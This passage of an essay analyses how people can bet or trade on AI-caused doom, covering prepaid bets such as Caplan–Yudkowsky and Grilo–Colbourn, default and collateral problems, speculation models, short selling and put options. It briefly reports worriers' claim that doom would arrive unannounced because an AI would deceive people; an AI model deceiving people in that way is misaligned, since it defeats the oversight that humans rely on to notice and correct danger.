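The price rose far more than people's fear of Marxists did. MacKenzie explains that the buyers didn't expect a payout, since they had no reason to think the seller would survive the disaster. They bought the insurance because its price moved with the rest of the credit market, which let them offset other positions, and they had to show they had offset those positions before they could record the profits on their deals. Other investors had sold about $100 billion of the insurance in forms that multiplied their gains and losses by around ten, and when the price rose, they could be forced to buy it back. Selling more was almost certainly a good long-term bet, but traders who had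 to revalue their positions at market prices feared that the price would rise further before it fell. At times the price made sense only if the default of one highly rated company would bring down almost all the others.

The buyers were right to doubt the sellers. The insurer AIG had sold protection on bundles of property-backed debt, and *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts its losses on that business at more than $30 billion. The US government eventually made $182.3 billion of assistance available to AIG. Banks had also bought protection from specialist bond insurers. According to figures in Euromoney's *Credit default swaps*, seven banks held about $95 billion of this protection in March 2008 and wrote down about $20 billion. The Canadian bank CIBC wrote down $4.7 billion on protection of $7.9 billion. These losses came in a crisis far milder than the one the end-of-the-world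 trade was supposed to cover, and with governments still there to rescue the insurers.

A pessimist about AI could copy the part that worked by buying a contract while it is cheap, selling it when other people become frightened, and collecting the winnings before any catastrophe. But this requires a buyer at the higher price. The banks had accounting reasons to buy insurance that would never pay, and nobody has such a reason to hold a contract on doom. By Tirole's argument, rational traders with a common prior can't expect to profit merely by reselling it to one another.

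A government could create demand for doom insurance by requiring AI companies to buy it. The insurance would then have a price that changed over time. But insurers would keep the premium in every world where they had any use for money, and would owe a payout only if doom happened, when nobody could collect it. Competition should therefore push the premium towards the cost of the paperwork, whether insurers thought the chance of doom was 1% or 50%.

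## Bets in which the optimist pays first

The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), proposed an "uninsurance" policy that works like insurance in reverse. The pessimist collects money today and pays out later, but only if things have turned out fine. This avoids a payout that nobody can use.

The pessimist can spend the optimist's payment whether or not doom is coming, but has to repay only if the world survives. The chance of doom therefore affects which terms the pessimist should accept, whereas it cancels out in a bet settled on a single later date. The more likely the pessimist thinks doom is, the less they expect to repay. Someone who gives doom a 50% chance sees only a 50% chance of having to pay a promised $200. If they value money equally at both dates, they should promise it for anything above $100 today.

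### Three recorded bets

Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known prepaid bet in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, the world has not ended as long as any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would have to pay even if machines had taken permanent control, which many people count as doom. Caplan would formally win if an asteroid killed everyone, though he couldn't collect. If Caplan dies of ordinary causes, the money goes to his heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt after inheriting more than $200.

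The largest of the three bets is between Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical about AI risk, and Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI instead of to Colbourn (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

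In 2026 Colbourn also made the same kind of bet as Yudkowsky, with larger sums and a much shorter wait. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world lasts until 2030. Caplan calls this a much better deal than the original bet because he doubles his money in less than four years.

| | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn | Caplan–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist pays | $100 | €10,000 | $250 |
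| Pessimist repays, before inflation adjustment | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
| Repayment date | 1 January 2030 | January 2028 | 1 January 2030 |
| Length | 13 years | 3 years 8 months | Under 4 years |
| Real annual rate | 5.5% | 21% | At least 19% |
| Pessimist's break-even chance of doom, no discounting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, discounting by 5% a year | 6% | 40% | About 40% |

The real annual rate is the optimist's yearly return after inflation if the pessimist repays. Money doubles over n years at an annual rate of 2<sup>1/n</sup> − 1.

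All three bets double the money, so a pessimist who values money equally at both dates breaks even at a 50% chance of doom before the deadline. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 5% a year for Yudkowsky and roughly 16% or more for Colbourn. People who value future money less break even at a lower chance of doom. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar 13 years away is worth 53 cents today, so Yudkowsky would have broken even at a 6% chance of doom before the deadline.

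Colbourn was close to his break-even point in the 2024 bet. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for human extinction was slightly after January 2028, so he expected to lose a little money.

### Which terms suit both sides

Suppose the optimist pays x now and the pessimist promises to pay y later, adjusted for inflation. The pessimist's probability of doom before the repayment date is p, and the optimist's is q. Let d now be the risk of default, the chance that the pessimist fails to pay even though the world survives. Both sides value a dollar on the repayment date at β dollars today, provided the world survives.

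1. A pessimist who intends to repay expects to owe y with probability 1 − p. They accept if x is at least β(1 − p)y.
2. The optimist gets y only if the world survives and the pessimist pays. They accept if β(1 − d)(1 − q)y is at least x.
3. Both accept if the repayment per dollar, y/x, is between 1/[β(1 − d)(1 − q)] and 1/[β(1 − p)].
4. Such a figure exists only if (1 − d)(1 − q) ≥ 1 − p.

The discount factor β scales both limits in the same proportion, so it does not affect whether the two sides can agree on terms.

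If the pessimist puts the chance of doom within ten years at 40%, the optimist puts it at 2%, and both discount future money by 3% a year, there is room for a bet. In exchange for $100 today, the optimist wants at least $137 back after ten years, and the pessimist will promise up to $224. If the optimist sees a 20% risk that the pessimist will default, the minimum rises to $171. If the optimist puts that risk above 39%, no repayment is acceptable to both.

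The risk of default rules out a bet more easily when the two sides disagree less. A pessimist who puts the chance of doom at 10%, which is close to Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, could not agree on terms with an optimist who puts it at 0.01% and sees even a 10% risk that the pessimist will default.

### Savings and cheaper credit

An optimist who doesn't bet can invest the money instead. Let R be what a dollar in ordinary investments grows to by the repayment date, after inflation, if the world survives. Those investments are worthless after doom, just like the pessimist's promise. The optimist therefore prefers the bet if

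(1 − q)(1 − d)y > (1 − q)Rx.

Dividing by 1 − q leaves (1 − d)y > Rx, so the optimist's probability of doom makes no difference. Someone who gave doom a 30% chance should still take Caplan's side if the terms beat the market.

Caplan and Grilo both compared their bets with the market in this way. Caplan described the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. Grilo's savings are in a fund that tracks global shares, which returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022. At that rate €10,000 would become about €12,000 by January 2028, so the bet was worthwhile if he expected to receive 60% of the promised €20,000. He expected 90%, which would be a return of about 17% a year.

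The pessimist has alternatives too. Suppose a pessimist wants to spend an extra $100 today and can find it in three ways.

| Source of the $100 | Cost in ten years if the world survives | Cost after doom |
|---|---|---|
| Savings that would have earned 3% a year | $134 | Nothing |
| Prepaid bet | $160 | Nothing |
| Bank loan at 5% a year | $163 | Nothing |

All three options cost nothing after doom, so the pessimist should choose the one that costs least if the world survives. That is using their savings, whether they think the chance of doom is 1% or 99%. While the savings last, the pessimist won't promise an optimist more than $134, and the optimist, who can also earn 3% elsewhere, won't accept less. At exactly $134 neither side gains anything, and any risk of default makes the optimist refuse.

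The two sides may be able to trade once the pessimist's savings have run out, because banks charge borrowers more than they pay savers. If the pessimist is sure to repay, any repayment between $134 and $163 leaves both better off than dealing with a bank would. But this gain doesn't depend on their disagreement, since two friends who both thought doom was impossible could split the bank's margin in the same way.

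Believing in doom can give someone a reason to spend their savings and then borrow. Suppose a person discounts the future by 2% a year out of impatience. If they were certain the world would survive, they would give up at most $122 in ten years for $100 today, so they would leave their savings alone. At a 40% chance of doom, they would give up as much as $203. They should therefore spend their savings first, then take the bet, and then borrow from the bank. But each step makes the next less attractive, because someone who is already spending heavily gets less out of another dollar today and will miss it more later.

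Colbourn still had savings when he bet with Grilo. He told other forum users that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even if he had borrowed €10,000 at 15% throughout, he would have owed about €16,700 by January 2028, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet.

He could also have sold some of his investments. But he expected them to more than double in value if the world survived, so he thought selling them would cost him more than betting. Someone with that expectation should accept the bet even if they are certain that doom won't happen. They would in effect be borrowing to invest, and their disagreement with the optimist would be about the return on shares and cryptocurrency if the world survives. One commenter on the bet pointed out this possibility.

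### Whether a prepaid bet is just a loan

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. *Loans are bets on doom* develops the same idea and calculates that $100 today for $200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. It suggests that landowners who expect doom consider a balloon mortgage, which leaves most or all of the repayment until the end of the term.

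Sumner is right about the financial side of the two Caplan bets. Yudkowsky and Colbourn escape repayment only if no humans are left on the Earth's surface, and a bank couldn't collect a debt then either. The inflation adjustment is unrelated to doom, though it makes the bets unusual as personal loans.

A prepaid bet can differ from a loan if its terms cancel the debt in cases where a lender could still demand repayment. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a deal in which bruce, a forum user, gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion people were alive on that date. If a catastrophe left half a billion survivors, Colbourn would owe nothing, while an ordinary borrower could still have to repay.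 This could be valuable to him if money and courts still worked, but they might not.

One of Caplan's readers had made a bet with Yudkowsky in 2008 that was even less like a loan. The reader paid $10, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives it. If nobody ever builds such an AI, Yudkowsky keeps the $10 and can still spend it. Ignoring interest, he breaks even at a 1% chance of having to pay. The bet depends mainly on how dangerous such an AI would be, so someone who expected it to arrive late but kill everyone could also take Yudkowsky's side.

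Sumner answered his own objection by suggesting that the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet was a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record where others would notice, and wasn't about the money. Colbourn later confirmed that publicity was a major motive for him. He wanted to show how seriously he took the risk, and he would rather have bet against someone who dismissed it altogether than against Grilo, whose outlook was close to his own.

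Someone might accept worse terms than a bank's for the publicity, which makes the bet weaker evidence of what they believe. If Yudkowsky valued the attention at $100, he could have accepted Caplan's $100 even if he thought doom had no chance of happening, because the money and attention together would cover the $200 repayment. Colbourn would have to value the attention at €10,000 for the same to apply to his bet with Grilo. This is a reason to treat the larger bet as stronger evidence of what he believes, though his hopes for his investments could also explain why he accepted it.

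Yudkowsky's account makes the 2017 bet even less informative. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match between a human champion and the program AlphaGo and the other on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He proposed the doom bet half in jest, to exploit Caplan's luck, and wrote that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

One commenter on the Colbourn bet thought it slightly harmful for people to accept losing terms for publicity and present the bet as a disagreement about facts. If this became common, onlookers could no longer learn anything from the odds. Colbourn denied that he was accepting losing terms, given his estimate of the chance of doom and the returns he expected.

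### How the optimist gets repaid

Jones thought that a pessimist with collateral could borrow a dollar today by promising to repay about $2 in 12 years, and that one without collateral might have to promise $4. A lender who finds those two offers equally good expects about half of the unsecured promises to fail. Jones saw "your own trustworthiness", rather than the apocalypse, as the pessimist's barrier to riches.

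Pessimists should spend their savings before they accept the bet, so one who follows this advice will be broke when repayment is due. The people surest of doom would promise the largest repayments, and their certainty often makes them the least likely to repay.

A generous promise of repayment can't reassure the optimist, because someone who doesn't expect to repay can promise any amount. A person who has a fatal illness and no heirs, or who plans to go bankrupt, might accept the same terms as a person who expects AI to kill everyone.

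#### Money in escrow

Escrow means that a third party holds money until a contract settles. It would protect the optimist, but it takes away the pessimist's reason to bet:

1. With no risk of default, the optimist still wants at least the market return, so y must be at least Rx.
2. To be sure of holding y on the repayment date, an account that earns the market return must start with y/R.
3. Since y is at least Rx, y/R is at least x.

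The pessimist therefore has to lock up at least as much as the optimist pays. Under the terms of the 2017 bet, with savings earning 3% a year, Yudkowsky would have received $100 and put about $136 into the account. That would have left him about $36 less to spend before doom than if he hadn't bet. One commenter on Colbourn's bet similarly argued that Colbourn would do better to donate the money to PauseAI than to lock it up.

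#### Houses and other collateral

A house is more promising security because, as a reader of Jones's proposal noted, a pessimist who mortgages one has both the house and the money until the end. Much of a house's price reflects its value in decades the pessimist doesn't expect to see, so giving up the right to the house in those decades is a small loss to them.

Banks already offer this trade to people with steady incomes, but it is hard for everyone else to arrange privately. Colbourn considered using a rental house he owned as security, but he had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. Contracts that run automatically on a blockchain could hold cryptocurrency instead, but they would have to hold much more than the debt to stay safe through a crash in its price. The pessimist would again have less to spend.

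*Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints* (Simsek, 2013) studies how disagreement affects loans of this kind. In the model, optimists about an asset borrow money to buy it and pledge it as collateral. The lenders think the asset is worth less than the borrowers think, so they are reluctant to lend much against it.

In a prepaid bet, the optimist is the lender, and disagreement about doom gives them no reason to undervalue the pessimist's house as collateral. Neither the house nor the loan is worth anything after doom, so the optimist cares only about what the house would sell for if the world survives.

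The difficulty returns if the two sides disagree about that world, as they might if Colbourn pledged his start-up shares. Suppose a borrower wants $50 and pledges shares worth $100. The lender thinks that if the world survives, the shares are equally likely to end up worth $200, $100 or $20. Ignoring interest, the lender has to ask for $65 back, because getting $65 in two of those cases and only the $20 shares in the third averages $50.

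A borrower who agrees about the $20 case expects to give up $50 on average if the world survives, which is a fair price. A borrower who gives that case only a 10% chance expects to give up $60.50, and may refuse. Being much more hopeful than the lender about the shares reaching $200 instead of $100 doesn't change what the borrower expects to give up, because the lender gets $65 either way. Simsek's general result is that what investors disagree about matters more than how much they disagree. Lenders who fear the bad case can quickly demand that buyers put up more of their own money. Simsek cites an estimate by the economist John Geanakoplos that buyers of mortgage-backed securities that later turned toxic had to put up about 6% of the price themselves in 2006 and more than 80% in 2009.

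#### Later payments and instalments

The two sides could also give the pessimist an extra year after the deadline to earn the repayment. The pessimist could then reach the deadline with no money and still hope to pay. In the formula, this is a later repayment date, with the pessimist's future wages as security. But many countries let people escape such debts through bankruptcy, and someone who fears powerful AI may also expect it to take their job.

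If the pessimist repays in instalments, the optimist learns of any trouble with repayment sooner. Bruce's deal has two payments, and the one due in July 2026 covers more than 60% of the original gift. If both arrive in full, the return is about 20% a year after inflation. The disadvantage for Colbourn is that only a catastrophe within the first 16 months would have spared him the first payment. Bruce published a template for such deals, hoping to make similar ones easier for others. It is a conditional gift deed, a written promise to make a gift if a condition holds. He warned that even this might not be enforceable.

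#### Reputation and donations

When the law can't enforce a bet, bettors rely on their reputations. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet among five people on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. One of them could owe $200,000, yet they chose an "honor commitment backed by reputation" over escrow.

Reputation can give the pessimist a reason to repay a prepaid bet too, since the debt falls due only if people are alive to remember it. Colbourn said that he valued his public reputation more than the amounts he was betting. But a pessimist who reaches the deadline still expecting doom within a year or two may not care much about a bad reputation. One commenter thought that such a person might even feel obliged to keep the money and spend it on preventing doom. Grilo had considered this, but he expected the danger to look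 much the same in 2027 as it had in 2024, and he expected Colbourn to pay.

When the payment is a donation, both sides have reasons to accept besides their disagreement about doom. Colbourn thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028, and Grilo preferred to have more money later for animal welfare. Both could have put the chance of doom at 10% and still wanted the deal. The deal could therefore pass the No-Betting-Pareto test, which a pure bet on doom fails.

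Grilo also found Colbourn's altruism reassuring, and could more easily explain the payment to his family as a donation. But because the €10,000 went to PauseAI, Colbourn would have to repay the debt from his other wealth. The donation therefore didn't change the risk of default, and other optimists noticed. Several commenters wanted to bet against Colbourn, one for a six-figure sum, and he had offered to bet up to $250,000. He reported that guaranteeing his payout was "proving quite a difficult" problem.

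### Does a pessimist who doesn't borrow mean it?

Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He argued that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. Few people can borrow that much, for the same reasons that prepaid bets are hard to arrange. But pessimists who own houses could often borrow more than they do, so a lack of lenders can't fully explain why they don't.

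How much a sincere pessimist should spend early depends on the chance of doom. Suppose someone has $1 million to spend over a lifetime, counting future earnings, and divides it between the next ten years and the years after. Assume each doubling of spending in either period brings the same benefit, and ignore interest and impatience. If p is the chance of doom at the end of the ten years, the best share to spend before then is 1/(2 − p).

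| Chance of doom in ten years | Spending before | Left for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% | $526,000 | $474,000 |
| 50% | $667,000 | $333,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $10,000 |

At a p(doom) of 10%, near Hubinger's figure, a person should spend only about 5% more than someone who ignores doom, and onlookers would never notice. At 50%, the increase is a third. Some people would need to borrow to spend that much, but most could start by saving less. Caplan's "massively" fits only people who are nearly certain of doom and expect it soon, so even a very high p(doom) isn't enough without a date.

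A pessimist who is right about doom can still lose the bet by getting the date wrong. *You can't really bet on doom* describes someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030, loses because those years bring record growth, and then sees the world end in 2032. A pessimist who borrowed on the same schedule would spend their last two years in debt.

A commenter on that essay argues that ordinary prudence makes sense even when doom is very likely. If there is a 95% chance that the universe disappears overnight, you plan for the 5% chance that it doesn't, because you will then want your retirement savings. This argument works for choices that matter only if the world survives, such as which pension fund to use, but not for the choice between spending today and saving, because money spent today brings a benefit whether or not the world survives. By the formula above, someone who thinks doom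 is 95% likely should spend about 95% of their wealth before the deadline.

The essay gives most weight to social pressure. People who expect to grow old can follow society's standard plan, but pessimists have to invent their own and explain it to friends and family. Campaigners have a further reason to live normally, because a government minister is unlikely to trust someone who has cashed in a pension to spend on pleasure before the world ends.

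People with fatal diagnoses are a better comparison. According to the essay, research finds moderate changes in their donations, investment and spending, but surprisingly little change in most of their economic behaviour apart from medical costs. Few people would conclude that these patients don't believe their doctors. If expecting to die has so little effect on spending, normal spending can't be strong evidence that someone doesn't expect AI to kill everyone.

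Pessimists may also have better uses for their effort than luxury. Someone who thinks doom can be prevented will want to work on preventing it, and according to the essay, many prominent pessimists devote their time and money to this. Living as normal also protects them from mistakes such as ruining their financial future, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*.

Heavy borrowing wouldn't prove that a pessimist is sincere either. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that most people who don't save for retirement are just failing to plan ahead, and that not saving also makes sense for someone who expects a utopia where money is meaningless. People who do save may be hoping that money saved now will still have value after powerful AI arrives.

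Caplan's charge is more persuasive when it concerns saving instead of borrowing. A pessimist can stop paying into a pension without a lender's permission, and spending savings is cheaper than taking out a loan. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who asked a computer science professor whether he was still saving for retirement and for his children's education. The professor had given AI a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years, but he avoided answering. Someone that confident should have had an answer ready, though if he was still saving, habit or his family's wishes could explain it as well as doubt could.

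## Buying and selling shares on the expectation of doom

A pessimist who can't find an optimist to pay them in advance can still trade in the stock market, where buyers and sellers don't have to trust each other or agree on what they are betting about. Two kinds of trade make money when prices fall. In a short sale, the pessimist borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has dropped. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value as the share price falls.

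Both trades pay only if the price falls while the pessimist can still spend the money. The pessimist therefore has to predict what other investors will come to believe, and when.

### Paying more than the dividends are worth

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, say that investors speculate if being able to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than they would if they had to hold it forever. In their example, a company pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period. Two groups of investors see the same dividend history but disagree about what it implies for future dividends. Everyone values a dollar next period at 75 cents today, and nobody can sell short.

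| | After a year without a dividend | After a year with a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's chance of a dividend next year | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Group 2's chance of a dividend next year | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value to group 1 if held forever | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to group 2 if held forever | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |
| Who owns the share | Group 1 | Group 2 |

The possibility of resale pushes the share's price above what either group thinks the dividends are worth. Group 2 always values the dividends more highly, at $1.45 after a year without a dividend and $1.91 after a year with one. If those were the prices, group 1 could buy for $1.45 after a year without a dividend, wait for the next dividend, and sell to group 2 for $1.91. Group 1 thinks this plan is worth $1.75, so its members bid the price up to at least that. Group 2 can now count on selling for $1.75 when the dividends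 stop, so it will pay $2.03 after a year with a dividend. Each increase leads to another, smaller one, until the prices reach $1.85 and $2.08.

At those prices, nobody wants to bid higher. After a year without a dividend, group 1 sees a 50% chance of having a dollar and a share worth $2.08 next year, and a 50% chance of only a share worth $1.85. The average is $2.46, which is worth $1.85 today.

Group 2 pays $2.08 for dividends that nobody thinks are worth more than $1.91. The no-trade theorems don't rule this out, because the two groups have different priors and neither changes its beliefs, whatever dividends are paid.

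A pessimist about AI can buy shares for the same reason. Suppose a share will pay $100 in ten years if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, an optimist who thinks doom has a 2% chance of arriving within ten years values the share at $98. A pessimist who thinks the chance is 40% would pay only $60 if they had to keep it. But if the pessimist thinks doom has a 1% chance of arriving this year, and expects to sell the share to the optimist for $98 next year, it is worth about $97 to them now.

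### Prices that leave out the pessimists

The economist Edward Miller had pointed out in 1977 that disagreement can raise prices even without resale. Bart and Masse (1981), in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, summarise his argument that a share's price reflects only the expectations of the most optimistic minority, the people who trade it. Someone who thinks the share is overpriced can refuse to own it, but can't push the price lower without selling short.

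Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose opinions about a share's future value are spread evenly between m − k and m + k. Let c be the discount that investors would want for the risk if they could all sell short freely. The price would then be m − c. If nobody can sell short, the price stays the same when k is less than c, but otherwise becomes

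m + k − 2√(kc).

If the average opinion is $100 and the discount is $10, the price with free short selling is $90. Without free short selling, the price is $100 when opinions run from $60 to $140, and $130 when they run from $10 to $190. The average opinion is the same in both cases, but the price is higher in the second because people disagree more.

Real investors can usually sell short, but they have to pay to borrow the share and put up more collateral if its price rises. Miller's argument implies that shares that divide opinion will earn lower returns, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether they do.

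In Scheinkman and Xiong's 2003 model, the disagreement comes from overconfidence. Two groups see the same news, but each trusts a different part of it too much. As their forecasts change, whichever group is more hopeful buys shares from the other. The price therefore includes the value of a resale option, the owner's chance to sell when the other group becomes more optimistic. If trading is free, owners sell as soon as that happens. Each sale brings only a tiny profit, but sales are so frequent that the option is worth a lot. This could help explain why internet shares made up 6% of the US stock market's value in the late 1990s but 20% of its trading.

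When people disagree about doom, share prices may not reflect the pessimists' views even if short selling is free. Someone who expects doom to come without warning gains nothing by selling short, so they have no reason to push the price down.

A short seller profits only if even the most optimistic investors become more worried about doom. Suppose everyone who owns the $98 share is an optimist at first. If a tenth of them become pessimists, they can sell to the others, and the price will hardly move as long as the others have enough money to buy. If everyone comes to believe that the chance of doom is 40%, the price falls to $60, and someone who sold short at $98 makes $38.

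### A trader who knows the date

Yudkowsky has argued that even certain knowledge of doom would be useless to a trader. If an infallible source told you that everyone would be dead in 2030, you should stop saving for retirement, but he thinks you still couldn't use the information to profit in the market over the next two years. He was responding to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who had argued that investors who expected powerful AI soon would push up interest rates.

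Traders who notice something early normally profit when everyone else notices it too. If a company is hiding losses, the losses eventually become public, the share price falls and the short seller makes money. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or collect, so a trader who expects doom can profit from it only if other people become convinced beforehand that it is coming and trade on that belief.

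Yudkowsky doubts that enough traders would bet on doom to move the market. Professional traders who had heard the argument would expect to be dead if they were right, and to be embarrassed and lose their jobs if they were wrong. He imagines that a week before the end, the best-informed 1% of bond traders will take time off to be with their families but won't change their trades. On this view, a calm market shows only that investors don't expect everyone to become convinced of doom in the next few years, and it would be just as calm if they were all about to die without realising it.

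Yudkowsky accepts that traders can profit from a disaster that other people soon recognise. The computer scientist Wei Dai reported large gains from guessing that people would notice Covid and that put options would then become more expensive. Traders might also profit from an approaching asteroid, because everyone could agree that it was coming. But even with Covid, Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone predicted the whole sequence of a crash, an even steeper recovery and then high inflation.

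His argument is much weaker if doom approaches slowly. One reply was that, before any catastrophe, economic growth might speed up and AI-assisted terrorism or wars might make the danger obvious. Prices could then move while traders still had time to spend their profits.

Cowen is suspicious of the expectation that doom would come without warning. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he describes a debate in which many worriers insisted that doom would come as a complete surprise because the AI would deceive people. Cowen replies that they must then expect their own arguments to persuade no more investors. He asks why they should believe those arguments now if twenty years of further evidence won't persuade anyone else.

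But worriers can expect their ideas to spread and still expect prices to stay high. They might convince voters, ministers and a tenth of shareholders without convincing the hopeful investors who set the price. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* starts from the same objection as Cowen's but ends up conceding to Yudkowsky that people who can't tell how or when doom will come have very little they can bet on.

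Fear of AI can move share prices before any of the feared harm has happened, even when the argument behind the fear is disputed. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI had pushed unemployment above 10% and set off a financial crisis. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the story may have helped cause that week's dip in the market. Cowen called the story "incorrect right off the bat", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026).

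That was a fear of lost jobs and lower spending, though, not of extinction. Investors who expect a recession can move their money from shares into something safer, but no investment is safe from extinction, so those who expect it would sell mainly to spend the money.

### When a put is worth buying

Suppose a pessimist uses savings to buy a put that lasts a year. By the end of the year, one of three things will have happened:

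- With probability r, investors take fright and prices crash while there is still time to spend the winnings. The pessimist gains G, after subtracting the cost of the put.
- With probability s, the world goes on without a crash, and the pessimist loses the cost of the put, L.
- With probability u, doom comes without warning. The pessimist's savings would have been useless anyway, so the put has cost them nothing.

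The expected gain is rG − sL, so the put is worth buying if

r/(r + s) > L/(G + L).

The left side is the chance of a scare, assuming that doom doesn't come without warning. The chance of doom without warning cancels out, as it does in a bet that settles on a single date.

If the put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 in a crash, L is $5,000 and G is $95,000, so the left side must be above 5%.

| | Scare in time | World goes on | Doom without warning | Expected gain |
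|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who expects a turbulent approach | 8% | 90% | 2% | $3,100 |
| Pessimist who expects no warning | 1% | 90% | 9% | −$3,550 |
| Optimist who expects a false alarm | 8% | 92% | 0% | $3,000 |

If both pessimists think doom would follow any scare, they both give doom a 10% chance, yet only one of them should buy the put. The optimist should buy it too, despite thinking that doom won't happen. So people who buy puts are betting on panic, and their purchases reveal little about whether they think the panic would be justified.

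If the buyer would otherwise have spent the $5,000 on a holiday, they also lose out if doom comes without warning, because they miss the holiday. The put is then worth buying only if rG is greater than (s + u)L. The turbulent pessimist and the optimist now each expect to gain $3,000, while the other pessimist expects to lose $4,000.

### Cowen's challenge to the worriers

Cowen addressed his challenge to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he wrote that he had never met one who understood finance as well as they understood other subjects. He listed ten answers that he considers bad, which people give when he asks whether they have considered shorting the market. He mostly did not explain what was wrong with them, and some are better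 than he suggests.

| Answer | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| I shouldn't have to gamble | Cowen replies that, given their other views, this would be hedging. It can protect them against a crash, but not against doom. |
| My friends and I made money on Nvidia, the AI chip company | They foresaw that AI would grow, which doesn't show that it is dangerous. |
| I don't know how to short, and amateurs shouldn't | They can learn, and the buyer of a put can't lose more than it cost. |
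| The market didn't predict Hitler or the Second World War | If investors overlook disasters, protection should be cheap. |
| The world may end too suddenly for me to cash in | This is a good answer from someone who expects no warning. |
| I don't know when the world will end | This is partly right, because puts expire and new ones cost money. |
| I can earn more by owning Nvidia | They can own Nvidia and buy puts as well. |
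| I'm not buying shares | This avoids losses in a crash but doesn't produce a gain. |
| I won't need money if the world is ending | They could still use it between the crash and the end. |
| If the world doesn't end, things will be great | Then they will hardly miss what they spent on puts. |

Cowen also found it odd that people who expect AI to be capable of destroying humanity never suggest that it might soon be able to help them short the market. He recommended that they keep spending a small percentage of their wealth on puts. He wrote that they wouldn't have to borrow money to do this, though "a real pessimist should". He wrote that they could also "go long volatility", which means buying contracts that gain when prices swing more widely in either direction.

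He also thinks that people who consider a short sale start to treat market prices as a test of their predictions, and that prices offer basically no support for doom. Such prices are reasonable evidence that fear of a crash soon isn't widespread, but much weaker evidence against doom without warning, since investors who expected that would have no reason to short.

Cowen returned to the subject in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), which quotes an objection from the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting the market a terrible idea. He sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless. Cowen suggests owning shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a very large fall in share prices. He thinks many of the bad scenarios, perhaps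 almost all, include a period of great worry when people could cash in their puts.

This advice answers Chivers only if such a period is likely enough. Cowen suspects that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't think AI will be that bad. The pessimist in the table who expects no warning has a simpler reason not to buy them, since there would be no time to profit. Cowen's suspicion is fairer of people who publicly predict years of visible AI disasters before the end and still don't buy protection.

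#### The cost of waiting

Even those people may find protection too expensive if they don't know when the scare will come. At $5,000 a year, twenty years of puts cost $100,000, which is as much as the puts would pay out in a crash. The pessimist makes $85,000 if the scare comes in the third year but loses $50,000 if it comes in the thirtieth, before counting what the money could have earned elsewhere.

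Betting on volatility has the same problem. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, and people can bet on it through funds that hold VIX futures. One of these funds lost 90% of its value in about five years, and the Covid crash only brought it back to its 2017 level.

A pessimist with a few million dollars could ask a bank to design a product with no fixed date. Strange Loop Canon suggests an "AI Collapse Linked Note" but warns that it would be complicated and expensive. The buyer would also depend on the bank being able to pay during the collapse.

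#### If AI shares rise first

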